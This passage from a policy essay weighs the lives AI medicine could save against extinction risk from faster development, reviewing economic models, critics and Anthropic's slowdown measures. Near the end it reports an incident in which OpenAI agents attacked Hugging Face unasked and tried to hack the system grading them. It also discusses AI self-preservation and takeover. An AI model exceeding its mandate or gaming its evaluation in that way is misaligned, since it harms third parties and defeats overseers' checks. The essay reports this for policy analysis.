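With 3.8 percent growth, it takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that the first sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last ones should wait much longer. They say the wait is longer because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses only a small part of output's total value when output is growing quickly.

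This is almost the reverse of the argument for going faster, since a more promising technology is a reason to wait in this model. The planner is cautious only because some of the harm is irreversible. The diminishing value of consumption isn't a factor, because the planner values everyone's last dollar as much as their first. The result holds only if the harm is large. In sectors where a disaster would destroy less than the technology produces, faster growth makes earlier adoption optimal.

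The model doesn't count deaths among people waiting for a cure, so its 40-to-60-year schedule would be much too slow for medical AI that worked. But Acemoglu and Lensman let sectors adopt the technology at different speeds, and one policy they consider would ban it only in those where it could do the most harm, until the risk is low enough. Medicine could then go ahead early if the dangers there were small.

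They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Barnett's examples of airplanes and anesthesia suggest otherwise. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by waiting and by scaling up, but can't undo an increase in scale. The firm may be too eager to scale up because it gains more than society does from success, or bears less of the harm from failure. The regulator doesn't know exactly how eager the firm is, or what the firm will learn in private.

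Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that privately learns of a danger can still go slower than the cap allows. How strict the cap should be depends on how dangerous the technology is.

### When standing still is dangerous

In the models of Jones and of Acemoglu and Lensman, a society that never adopts AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. If humanity stopped developing technology, these dangers would remain, and one of them would eventually destroy it.

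Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a 0.2 percent yearly risk of extinction to reach safety. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and the risk is about 4.9 percent. If progress stops at that stage for 500 years, the risk over those years is 63 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that returning to the world of 1924 might lower the danger for a while, but that humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

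This gives no reason to expect a safer stage, so they add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger. As people get richer, each dollar given up matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. The diminishing value of consumption makes Jones's planner refuse to gamble for wealth, but here it helps make growth safer.

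The result applies to speeding up everything that affects the danger, including vaccines and the detection of new diseases. It may not hold if only the dangerous part speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the technology they guard against advances faster than before. The chance of long-term survival can then fall to zero. A frontier lab that speeds up progress in its models' capabilities while alignment research and government move at their old pace may be much closer to this example than to the main result.

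Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the danger of making new discoveries, as distinct from the danger of living with old ones. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running it sooner changes when that risk occurs but not how large it is. But if experiments become more dangerous when people rush them, faster growth adds risk. In the newer version of their paper, they conclude that some positive rate of growth minimizes the total risk and that this rate "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and also lowers the total risk.

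However, the paper explains that the safest growth rate can be finite, in which case going faster than that adds risk. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes this passage but draws the lesson that risk is "not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Nobody has measured the safest growth rate for AI.

### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is mostly about what happens while people wait.

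| Model | Is there a catastrophe risk without further AI progress? | What does waiting do? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | No | Only postpones the benefits | Accept little risk for wealth, but 25–30% if AI also halves the death rate (risk aversion of 2 or 3) |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | No | Reveals whether the technology is dangerous | Adopt over about 40 to 60 years |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Yes, from existing technology | Prolongs the danger | Balanced growth lowers total risk, up to a point |

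Jones ends *The A.I. Dilemma* by mentioning a possibility that his analysis leaves out. If safety research can lower the risk, it may be best to delay AI until further research stops helping, and only then decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a delay when the productivity of safety research is unknown. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows a delay of at most a year. The lab first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops its AI models at the original pace. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow the original path, and can use much of the rest for more safety work.

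If safety research is only just productive enough for one version of this plan to meet both limits, the total risk is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. In that case, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent. These estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the same 75 percent figure used in Gan's racing model.

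The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of control over AI. If that killed everyone, Jones's planner with risk aversion of 2 would reject even the remaining 8 percent risk in exchange for infinite wealth, but would easily accept it if AI also halved the death rate. So even after the safety work is done, whether the risk is worth taking can depend on whether AI's main benefit is wealth or health.

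### Who makes the choice

The recommendations in these papers are for a planner who chooses for society, and no lab is in that position. A lab may weigh other people's benefits and harms differently than the planner would. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that count only part of the damage adopt the new technology too quickly. In the two-rival race modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the planner counts the ruin of both rivals, and the rival that worries most about the other's carelessness has the strongest incentive to race.

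People's attitudes to risk differ too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes relative risk aversion above 1 for a benevolent planner, but warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may make the actual decision. In his slides, Jones notes that logarithmic utility justifies a 33 percent risk of extinction and wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If so, a founder could sincerely care about everyone's well-being and still accept a gamble for abundance that most of the people it affects would refuse.

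## What do critics say the argument leaves out?

Jones assumes a fixed risk of extinction and asks whether AI's benefits are worth it. Many critics of going faster think the risk depends on how quickly people build the technology. Others object to who is taking the gamble, or doubt that anyone needs superintelligence to cure diseases.

### How much danger does speed add?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most pessimistic of these critics. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call on nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly wipe out humanity. If they are right, the fifth premise (that the extra speed adds no risk worth more than the gain) is wrong, because a superintelligence that arrived a year early would cure nobody. Bostrom replies that "if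 nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, of age or disease, which is true, but those deaths usually leave other people alive.

The fear rests partly on a theory called instrumental convergence, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) summarizes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A sufficiently capable AI would probably try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. If its goals differ from ours and it is much more capable than we are, it may take what we need.

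Amodei disputed this reasoning in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He thinks they assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, and that real models don't do this.

thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a strawman and quotes Yudkowsky's answer, that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that wants both paperclips and staples has as much use for resources as one that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky seems right about this. Amodei's better point is that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how hard it is to predict their behavior from first principles. But if his experience has shown him why this particular prediction will fail, he should lay out the reasons, as Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains. Not knowing what a system will want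 is no reason to expect it to be harmless.

Amodei doesn't expect that either. In the same essay, he finds it plausible that some models will behave in coherent and destructive ways, and he warns that models across the industry could fail together because labs train them with similar techniques. By November he was arguing that the danger depends on choices. He writes that the risk of someone using a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them, and that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make these risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

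Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), saying that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement.

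The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the group would accept some racing, but would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei's proposals would cause a much shorter delay. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. (Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.) Lifland estimates that if Amodei's rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially,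 but he doesn't say how much delay he thinks the world needs. Lifland doesn't say how long "many years" is either.

The earlier count of lives gives a rough idea of how long a delay could be worthwhile. If AI-led medicine would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers extinction risk by 0.38 percentage points. If safety research keeps halving the risk at regular intervals, waiting remains worthwhile until another year would reduce the risk by less than 0.38 points.

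| Risk if nobody waits | Time for safety work to halve it | Best wait | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 years | About 8 years | 1.1% |
| 20% | 10 years | About 19 years | 5.5% |
| 2% | 2 years | Under 2 years | 1.1% |
| 2% | 10 years | None | 2% |

These starting risks are only illustrations, but 20 percent isn't an extreme figure among people who work on AI safety. One critic of Amodei's January essay guessed that AI would have about a 20 percent chance of taking over even if Anthropic were three months ahead of its rivals and could spend that lead on safety. The same critic thought that two or three years would make the risk substantially lower. (A takeover might not kill everyone, so the risk of extinction would be somewhat smaller.)

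Even though the table counts only people alive today, its best option is still to wait many years if the danger is high. It also shows that waiting until the risk is "very small" can be a mistake. In the second row, people should go ahead with a 5.5 percent risk because safety work is so slow that more of them would die waiting than the extra work would save.

This objection survives Amodei's reply, because he agrees that the risk depends on how people build AI, and he now wants to build it more slowly. In January he called any substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going, according to a passage in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a forum discussion of his essay. How quickly waiting reduces the danger remains in dispute, and nobody has measured it.

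### Can anything make up for extinction?

If a cure arrives ten years late, everyone born after that can still have it, but nobody can have it after extinction. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the classic argument for treating delay and extinction very differently.

He began by arguing that delay would mean an enormous loss of possible lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. Every second that humanity delays settling it therefore loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If future minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

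This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Since 1 percent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. (Existential risk here includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, as well as extinction.)

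A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. When only living people are counted, the delay must lower the risk by 0.38 percentage points, nearly four million times as much. Disputes about clinical trials could not change the required reduction by that much.

The essay also considers the person-affecting view. On that view, extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a loss Bostrom considered broadly comparable in scale to those from poverty and disease. But if some people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, they have a strong reason to want it soon. Someone who holds this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Häggström writes that Bostrom's new paper shocked people who knew him as an advocate of reducing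 existential risk, but a section of the earlier essay already contained much of its reasoning.

Barnett defends one of his replies to *Astronomical Waste* by contrasting AI with an asteroid. A large enough asteroid could end all complex life, but AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist afterwards and could settle the galaxies. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be an absolute disaster for eight billion people, but he thinks we should weigh it against the billions whom AI could save, without adding 10^23 future lives to the losses.

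Barnett's argument only works if the AI civilization that replaced ours would be worth about as much. Barnett thinks it is confused to suppose that only biological minds can matter morally. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the replacement would be worthless, because the systems felt nothing or cared about nothing of value, Bostrom's one-percentage-point cut in risk would still be worth a delay of a million years. To avoid that conclusion, Barnett would have to be almost certain about the moral worth of machines that don't exist yet.

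His other reply, that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, is stronger. He says a defender of delay has to show that delay would change the far future permanently and predictably, not just postpone the same handover to AI. If delay doesn't lower the risk at all, the number of people who might live in other galaxies is irrelevant. But extinction is one of the few events whose distant effects are easy to predict. If humans die out, there will still be none in a thousand years, so a delay that prevented extinction would have a lasting effect.

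Häggström says some of Bostrom's estimates are so large that even a 10^-30 chance of catastrophe would imply trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took that literally would have to avoid even ordinary actions such as crossing the street. Häggström now regards future generations as an "impractical detour" in the case against AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough.

The objection is to the fifth premise. It holds if waiting reduces the risk at all and possible future people matter even slightly. It doesn't show that delay is harmless, because a cure that arrived ten years late would not help the people who had died waiting.

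### Who agreed to the gamble?

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. Sane passengers would decline, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

He compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote the paper. He accepts that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But he argues that nobody knows the probability of disaster, that eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asked his passengers.

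A defender of speed would say the taxi is carrying someone having a heart attack. That is a fair correction, because five minutes could save the patient's life, and the patient might reasonably tell the driver to jump. But the other passengers might refuse, and it isn't obvious that the patient can decide for them.

People disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He gave his own as 2 percent, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name a figure but says his limit is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He adds that a lab can't apply such a limit separately to each new model. If every release had a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would be more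 likely dead than alive after 35 releases.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't extend well to technologies that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, but without vetoes, some people bear risks they never accepted. In the 2025 paper, he therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 essay, he says he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

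Häggström criticizes Bostrom and Amodei for ignoring consent. Because survivors could live so much longer, Bostrom recommends launching superintelligence immediately in some cases even when the chance of doom is 95 percent. Yet Häggström says the paper contains "not a word about consent", which he finds shockingly elitist. He also objects to the end of Amodei's January essay, where Amodei calls on humanity to find the courage to prevail and writes that there is "no time to lose". Häggström thinks a man who sees himself as leading humanity to victory might launch superintelligence without asking everyone else.

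Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion of his paper. He wrote that in his surgery analogy, the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the tradeoffs to help the patient choose. He thinks one can study the consequences of launching at different times without settling who ought to decide. He also expects the actual process won't be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so for him the main question is how people with some influence might nudge it.

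This is a good defense of writing the paper, since a doctor who calculates that surgery would extend a patient's life hasn't operated on anyone. But it doesn't justify a lab acting on the paper's calculation. A surgeon couldn't justify operating by saying that the patient would probably never get a fair say anyway.

A more direct reply is that people haven't consented to delay either. Suppose governments block a technology that would have cured a woman's cancer. She dies because of a decision that other people made, perhaps against her wishes. Barnett similarly writes that caution across a whole society usually requires coercion, and that he would rather start from a presumption of liberty. One critic answered this kind of argument by distinguishing harm from a failure to help. A factory whose pollution causes cancer has harmed its neighbors, but a scientist who retires a year before finding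 the cure hasn't harmed the patients. Forcing the scientist to retire is a harder case. Even so, the woman's right to risk her own life doesn't give her or a lab the right to risk everyone else's.

The choice also affects people differently. Suppose AI would either kill everyone or add 20 years to each person's life. If only length of life counts, a 20-year-old who expects 60 more years should accept at most a 25 percent risk, while an 80-year-old who expects nine more should accept up to 69 percent. No single level of risk suits both of them, so someone has to decide whose interests come first.

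This objection applies even if all five premises are true. At most, they show that going faster would be good for people. The argument also needs the premise that it is acceptable for a company to impose the gamble on everyone. A worldwide vote is very unlikely, and Häggström admits that nothing like the informed elections he wants exists today. But there are weaker forms of consent. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that governments be able to block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally. Lifland expects contested judgment calls, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits in the public's interest.

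### Do people want the longest possible life?

People who argue for speed usually measure AI's benefits in deaths prevented or years of life gained. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a calculation in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) leaves out other things ordinary people care about. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, he wrote, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

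Häggström suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He calls it paternalism to insist that such people are confused about what they really want, and he isn't willing to be paternalistic about a gamble that would probably kill them.

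Bostrom considers one of these wishes in the paper. Parents who care about their children have a reason to prefer a later and safer launch, but people who care about their aging parents have a reason to prefer an earlier one, so he concludes that such concerns mostly cancel out. This seems too quick, because many parents would gladly give up some of their own years to make their children safer, and fewer would want their children to take a serious risk for their parents' sake.

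He said only that the wish for the world not to end belonged to an analysis he had "lamely" set aside for possible future work. He was more optimistic about the wish for a familiar world. Most technology is already a black box to its users, he wrote, and AI could help by explaining things better. But an explanation might not satisfy someone who likes the world as it is. Another commenter pointed out that many people, religious or not, find the pursuit of immortality repellent, and that they couldn't avoid living in the society it produced.

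The harshest criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this discussion took place. He wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of living forever, and humanity would probably be extinct. He also thinks any elected politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. A strict person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of existing people, implies that nothing would be wrong with this outcome.

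People may not care about posterity as much as he says. A defender of Bostrom's approach pointed to falling birth rates, people's financial habits and weak action on climate change. The same commenter quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way" don't think human extinction is uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments often leave future generations large debts and spend much less on them than on current citizens.

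Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. He is right, but a little concern may not change the timing much. Suppose people value humanity's survival after their own deaths a tenth as much as their own remaining lives. Extinction would then be 10 percent worse for each of them, and the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.38 to about 0.35 percentage points. If they valued humanity's survival as much as their own remaining lives, it would fall to 0.19.

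Another commenter got a more dramatic result from the model that Bostrom uses to find the best date for launching superintelligence. The commenter recalculated it for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for all future generations, and reported that the best date was very sensitive to this willingness. But in that calculation people give up the full 10 percent by waiting, however little safety the last few years add.

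This objection applies to the first premise as well as the fifth, since AI's gains are smaller if many people don't want the world it would create. It is convincing against anyone who promises 1,000-year lives and assumes everybody would take a large risk to get them. It is much less convincing against the promise of a cure for Alzheimer's disease, since hardly anyone would object to a cure and it would also help people's children.

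The usual comparison also leaves out futures that people might consider worse than extinction. Several commenters worried that a small group might align AI to itself and dominate everyone else permanently. One reply was that the rich would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines did everything better, but people have often wanted power over others for its own sake. Medicine that extended life indefinitely would be no comfort to someone who could never escape that domination.

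### Could narrower AI deliver the cures?

Some critics think people can have most of the benefits without building superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, revised March 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is all three of highly capable, autonomous and general. People would instead build what he calls Tool AI, in which at least one of these features is missing or limited. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, was extremely capable but very narrow.

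He divides the danger by how many of the features a system has:

- A system with only one, such as an automatic bidder in an auction, is the least worrying.
- Systems with two are more useful and need much more careful management.
- Nobody should build systems that fully have all three, at least for now.

In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, he writes, so the way to speed it up is to give them powerful tools. He calls the longer wait for cures to all diseases "a real cost", but thinks humanity can always build superintelligence later, once it can guarantee safety, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That is true of a short wait, but over thirty years at the present death rate, the number of deaths would equal nearly a quarter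 of today's population.

Aguirre also argues that a promise to keep people in control of an autonomous tool should come with a numerical estimate of how likely the tool is to exceed its limits, and a reason to believe the estimate. Engineers already provide this for other safety-critical machines. He hopes that mathematical proofs about software could eventually supply such guarantees, though so far they work only for short programs and simple properties.

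Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, continued to make the case in a series of essays called *A Better Path for AI*. He discussed them in a May 2026 podcast from the institute, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. He wants purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

Barnett replies that narrow tools would be too slow because medical progress depends on many other industries. He also says that the usefulness of general-purpose agents is "precisely what makes them risky", so removing the danger would remove much of the benefit.

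This is plausible for the hardest problems, such as aging. But rentosertib and zasocitinib both came from narrow tools, and a general-purpose agent would improve on those tools only if it also made trials faster or found better targets.

The higher the risk from superintelligence, the longer it would be worth waiting for narrow tools to produce the same cures. Assume again that AI-led medicine would prevent half of all deaths, and that the tools themselves add no extinction risk. If superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the tools would be the better choice even if their cures came up to about 26 years later. With a 1 percent chance, the limit would be under three years. So Barnett, who thinks the risk is very low, and Aguirre can both be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

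Narrow AI can still be dangerous, however. In the comments on *The Costs of Caution*, a forum post about what is lost by delaying AI, one reader warned that a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would already threaten civilization. Another said there was no need to slow down the most exciting applications of AI, since many of them don't use language models. Both comments could easily be about the same kind of system. A third reader asked why the companies that own AI would use it to help the poor, when people already die of diseases that medicine can cure. This objection applies to Aguirre's tools as much as to superintelligence.

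Stopping at tool AI would also require someone to enforce that limit. If the United States stopped at tools and another country didn't, patients might get the cures earlier, but everyone would face the danger that Aguirre wants to avoid. He doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and says that even managing the tools would require will and coordination.

The objection weakens the second premise, that gains come sooner if AI capabilities advance sooner. The objection holds for the many diseases where better tools and faster trials would be enough. It doesn't show that narrow AI could do everything superintelligence might, and Aguirre doesn't claim that narrow AI could.

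A breakthrough against aging that didn't need superintelligence would save lives directly and also make waiting for superintelligence safer. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then spend 50 years making AI safe, with about the same risk of dying in the meantime as less than ten years of waiting carries today. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusions completely. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as a reason to pause as late as possible, when the tools available during the pause would be most useful.

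## Do the labs behave as the argument predicts?

If a lab moves fast because it believes in AI's benefits, it should sometimes do things that a company chasing profit or victory would not. It might give up revenue to release its models sooner, offer them cheaply or for free, fund medical research, and be content to see a rival finish first. Frontier labs do some of these things, but usually in ways that other motives would explain just as well.

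### Signs of a lab that hurries for patients

Anthropic can point to revenue it gave up. In October 2026, after the press obtained an AI safety bill Anthropic had drafted, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticized the company's response. Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

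But Anthropic gave up revenue to release a model later, whereas a lab in a hurry to help patients would give up revenue to release one sooner. In the racing model, this suggests that Anthropic puts a high weight on harm (φ), but it isn't evidence about the weight it puts on benefits (θ). Amodei also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them. The safeguards presumably sometimes get in the way of ordinary research, in which case Anthropic accepted a small loss to medicine for the sake of safety.

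The wait may also have less flattering explanations. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* suggested that the talk of danger might be mostly marketing, or a cover story for having too little computing power to serve the public. Either could also have led to a small release in April and a general one in June.

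Cheap or free access is a weak test of a lab's motives. Users seem to keep most of the value of AI chatbots, but a profit-seeking company trying to build a large market would also allow that. Altman wants to give everyone access to AI, and Zuckerberg wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence, but both goals are also good for sales. A lab would reveal more by giving its best model to people who will never be good customers, such as doctors treating tuberculosis in poor countries.

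Google's side has made the largest commitment to medicine mentioned so far. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis runs, raised $2.1 billion in 2026, enough to pay for one or two approved drugs at the average costs given earlier, though its investors expect a return. Anthropic has a biology lab, and Amodei has campaigned for faster drug approval. His campaign is evidence that he wants the cures themselves, because much of the wait for them comes from clinical trials, which someone who wanted only to sell AI would have less reason to care about. Zuckerberg's letter promised no cures, so it would be unfair to judge Meta by this standard.

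Every lab seems to care who wins. Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But labs are far less willing to share their methods for building better models. Several have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks they are falling short partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

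A lab that cared only about getting cures soon would publish whatever made its models better. But a lab might keep its findings secret to protect people, since a careless company or a hostile government could use them too. So a secretive lab does care who builds transformative AI first, though not necessarily because it wants to win for its own sake.

The labs' response to a slowdown that applied to everyone would be a better test. A lab that was hurrying so that patients benefit sooner should object to such a slowdown unless the delay made AI safer. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for limits on the whole industry.

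### How Anthropic came to ask for a slowdown

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that such a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

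Amodei doesn't say that patients would have died because of a pause, but his reasoning fits a calculation that counts those deaths. If AI-led medicine would eventually prevent half of all deaths, a six-month delay would lose about 15 million lives, and it would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.19 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. If the time really would have been useless, even a short pause would not have been worthwhile. But people other than researchers could have used the time. In the same essay, Amodei welcomes a slower pace partly because society needs time for public deliberation about AI, which was also true in 2023.

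By January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its own successors. Even so, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked governments only for limited rules. He worried that stronger ones could destroy economic value, coerce people who doubted the risks and might be right, and provoke a backlash. He saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but said that would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". He considered a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on, so his main objection again had little to do with patients.

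In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

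Concern for patients doesn't easily explain that condition. A pause at Anthropic would delay cures only until a rival had an equally good model, which means at most a month if the rival is a month behind and up to two years if it is two years behind. So a lab that was hurrying for patients would be most willing to pause when it had no lead, whereas Anthropic's policy makes it more willing to pause when it has one. The policy does make sense for a company that fears losing its place to a rival, or fears that a less careful rival would take it.

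Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons, and both concern danger:

- AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because labs were using AI to build the next generation of AI. This process is called recursive self-improvement.
- In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack into the system that was grading their performance. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

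These look like the kind of evidence he asked for in January. The cures were still at the top of his essay, and his forecast for them was no less optimistic than before.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have, so they could verify its safety promises. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. He wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead.

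### What the 14-day wait does

A lab that has just trained a better model can immediately use it to develop the next one, for instance by having it write code for experiments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt, so people can study the new model and use it for safety work before it contributes to its successor.

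The rule covers only the new model, so Anthropic's researchers can continue capability research with older models during the wait. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He said the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing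 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Lifland has estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. The table converts his median estimates into lives lost, using the earlier assumptions that AI-led medicine prevents half of all deaths and that slowing AI delays that medicine by the same amount of time.

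| Measure | Delay to the most capable AI | Lives lost | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days | 170,000–250,000 | 0.002–0.003 points |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 4 weeks | 2.4 million | 0.03 points |
| 60–90-day wait, required by law | 3.5–5 months | 9–13 million | 0.11–0.16 points |

The six-week postponement of pretraining causes an estimated delay of only 2 to 3 days because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figures in the first two rows are upper limits on the lives lost, because a rival that didn't wait might deliver the cures anyway.

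These are large numbers of people, but the required cuts in risk are tiny. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, every measure in the table is easily worth it. A lab leader could therefore have adopted all of them whether they cared a great deal about patients or not at all.

Amodei, however, judges the six-week delay by its effect on the race between labs. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called it "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, yet it may delay the most capable AI by only two or three days. So the delay sets a lab back substantially in the race but harms patients very little. Amodei's focus on the race suggests that competition is what limits how far he will go.

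### How people reacted

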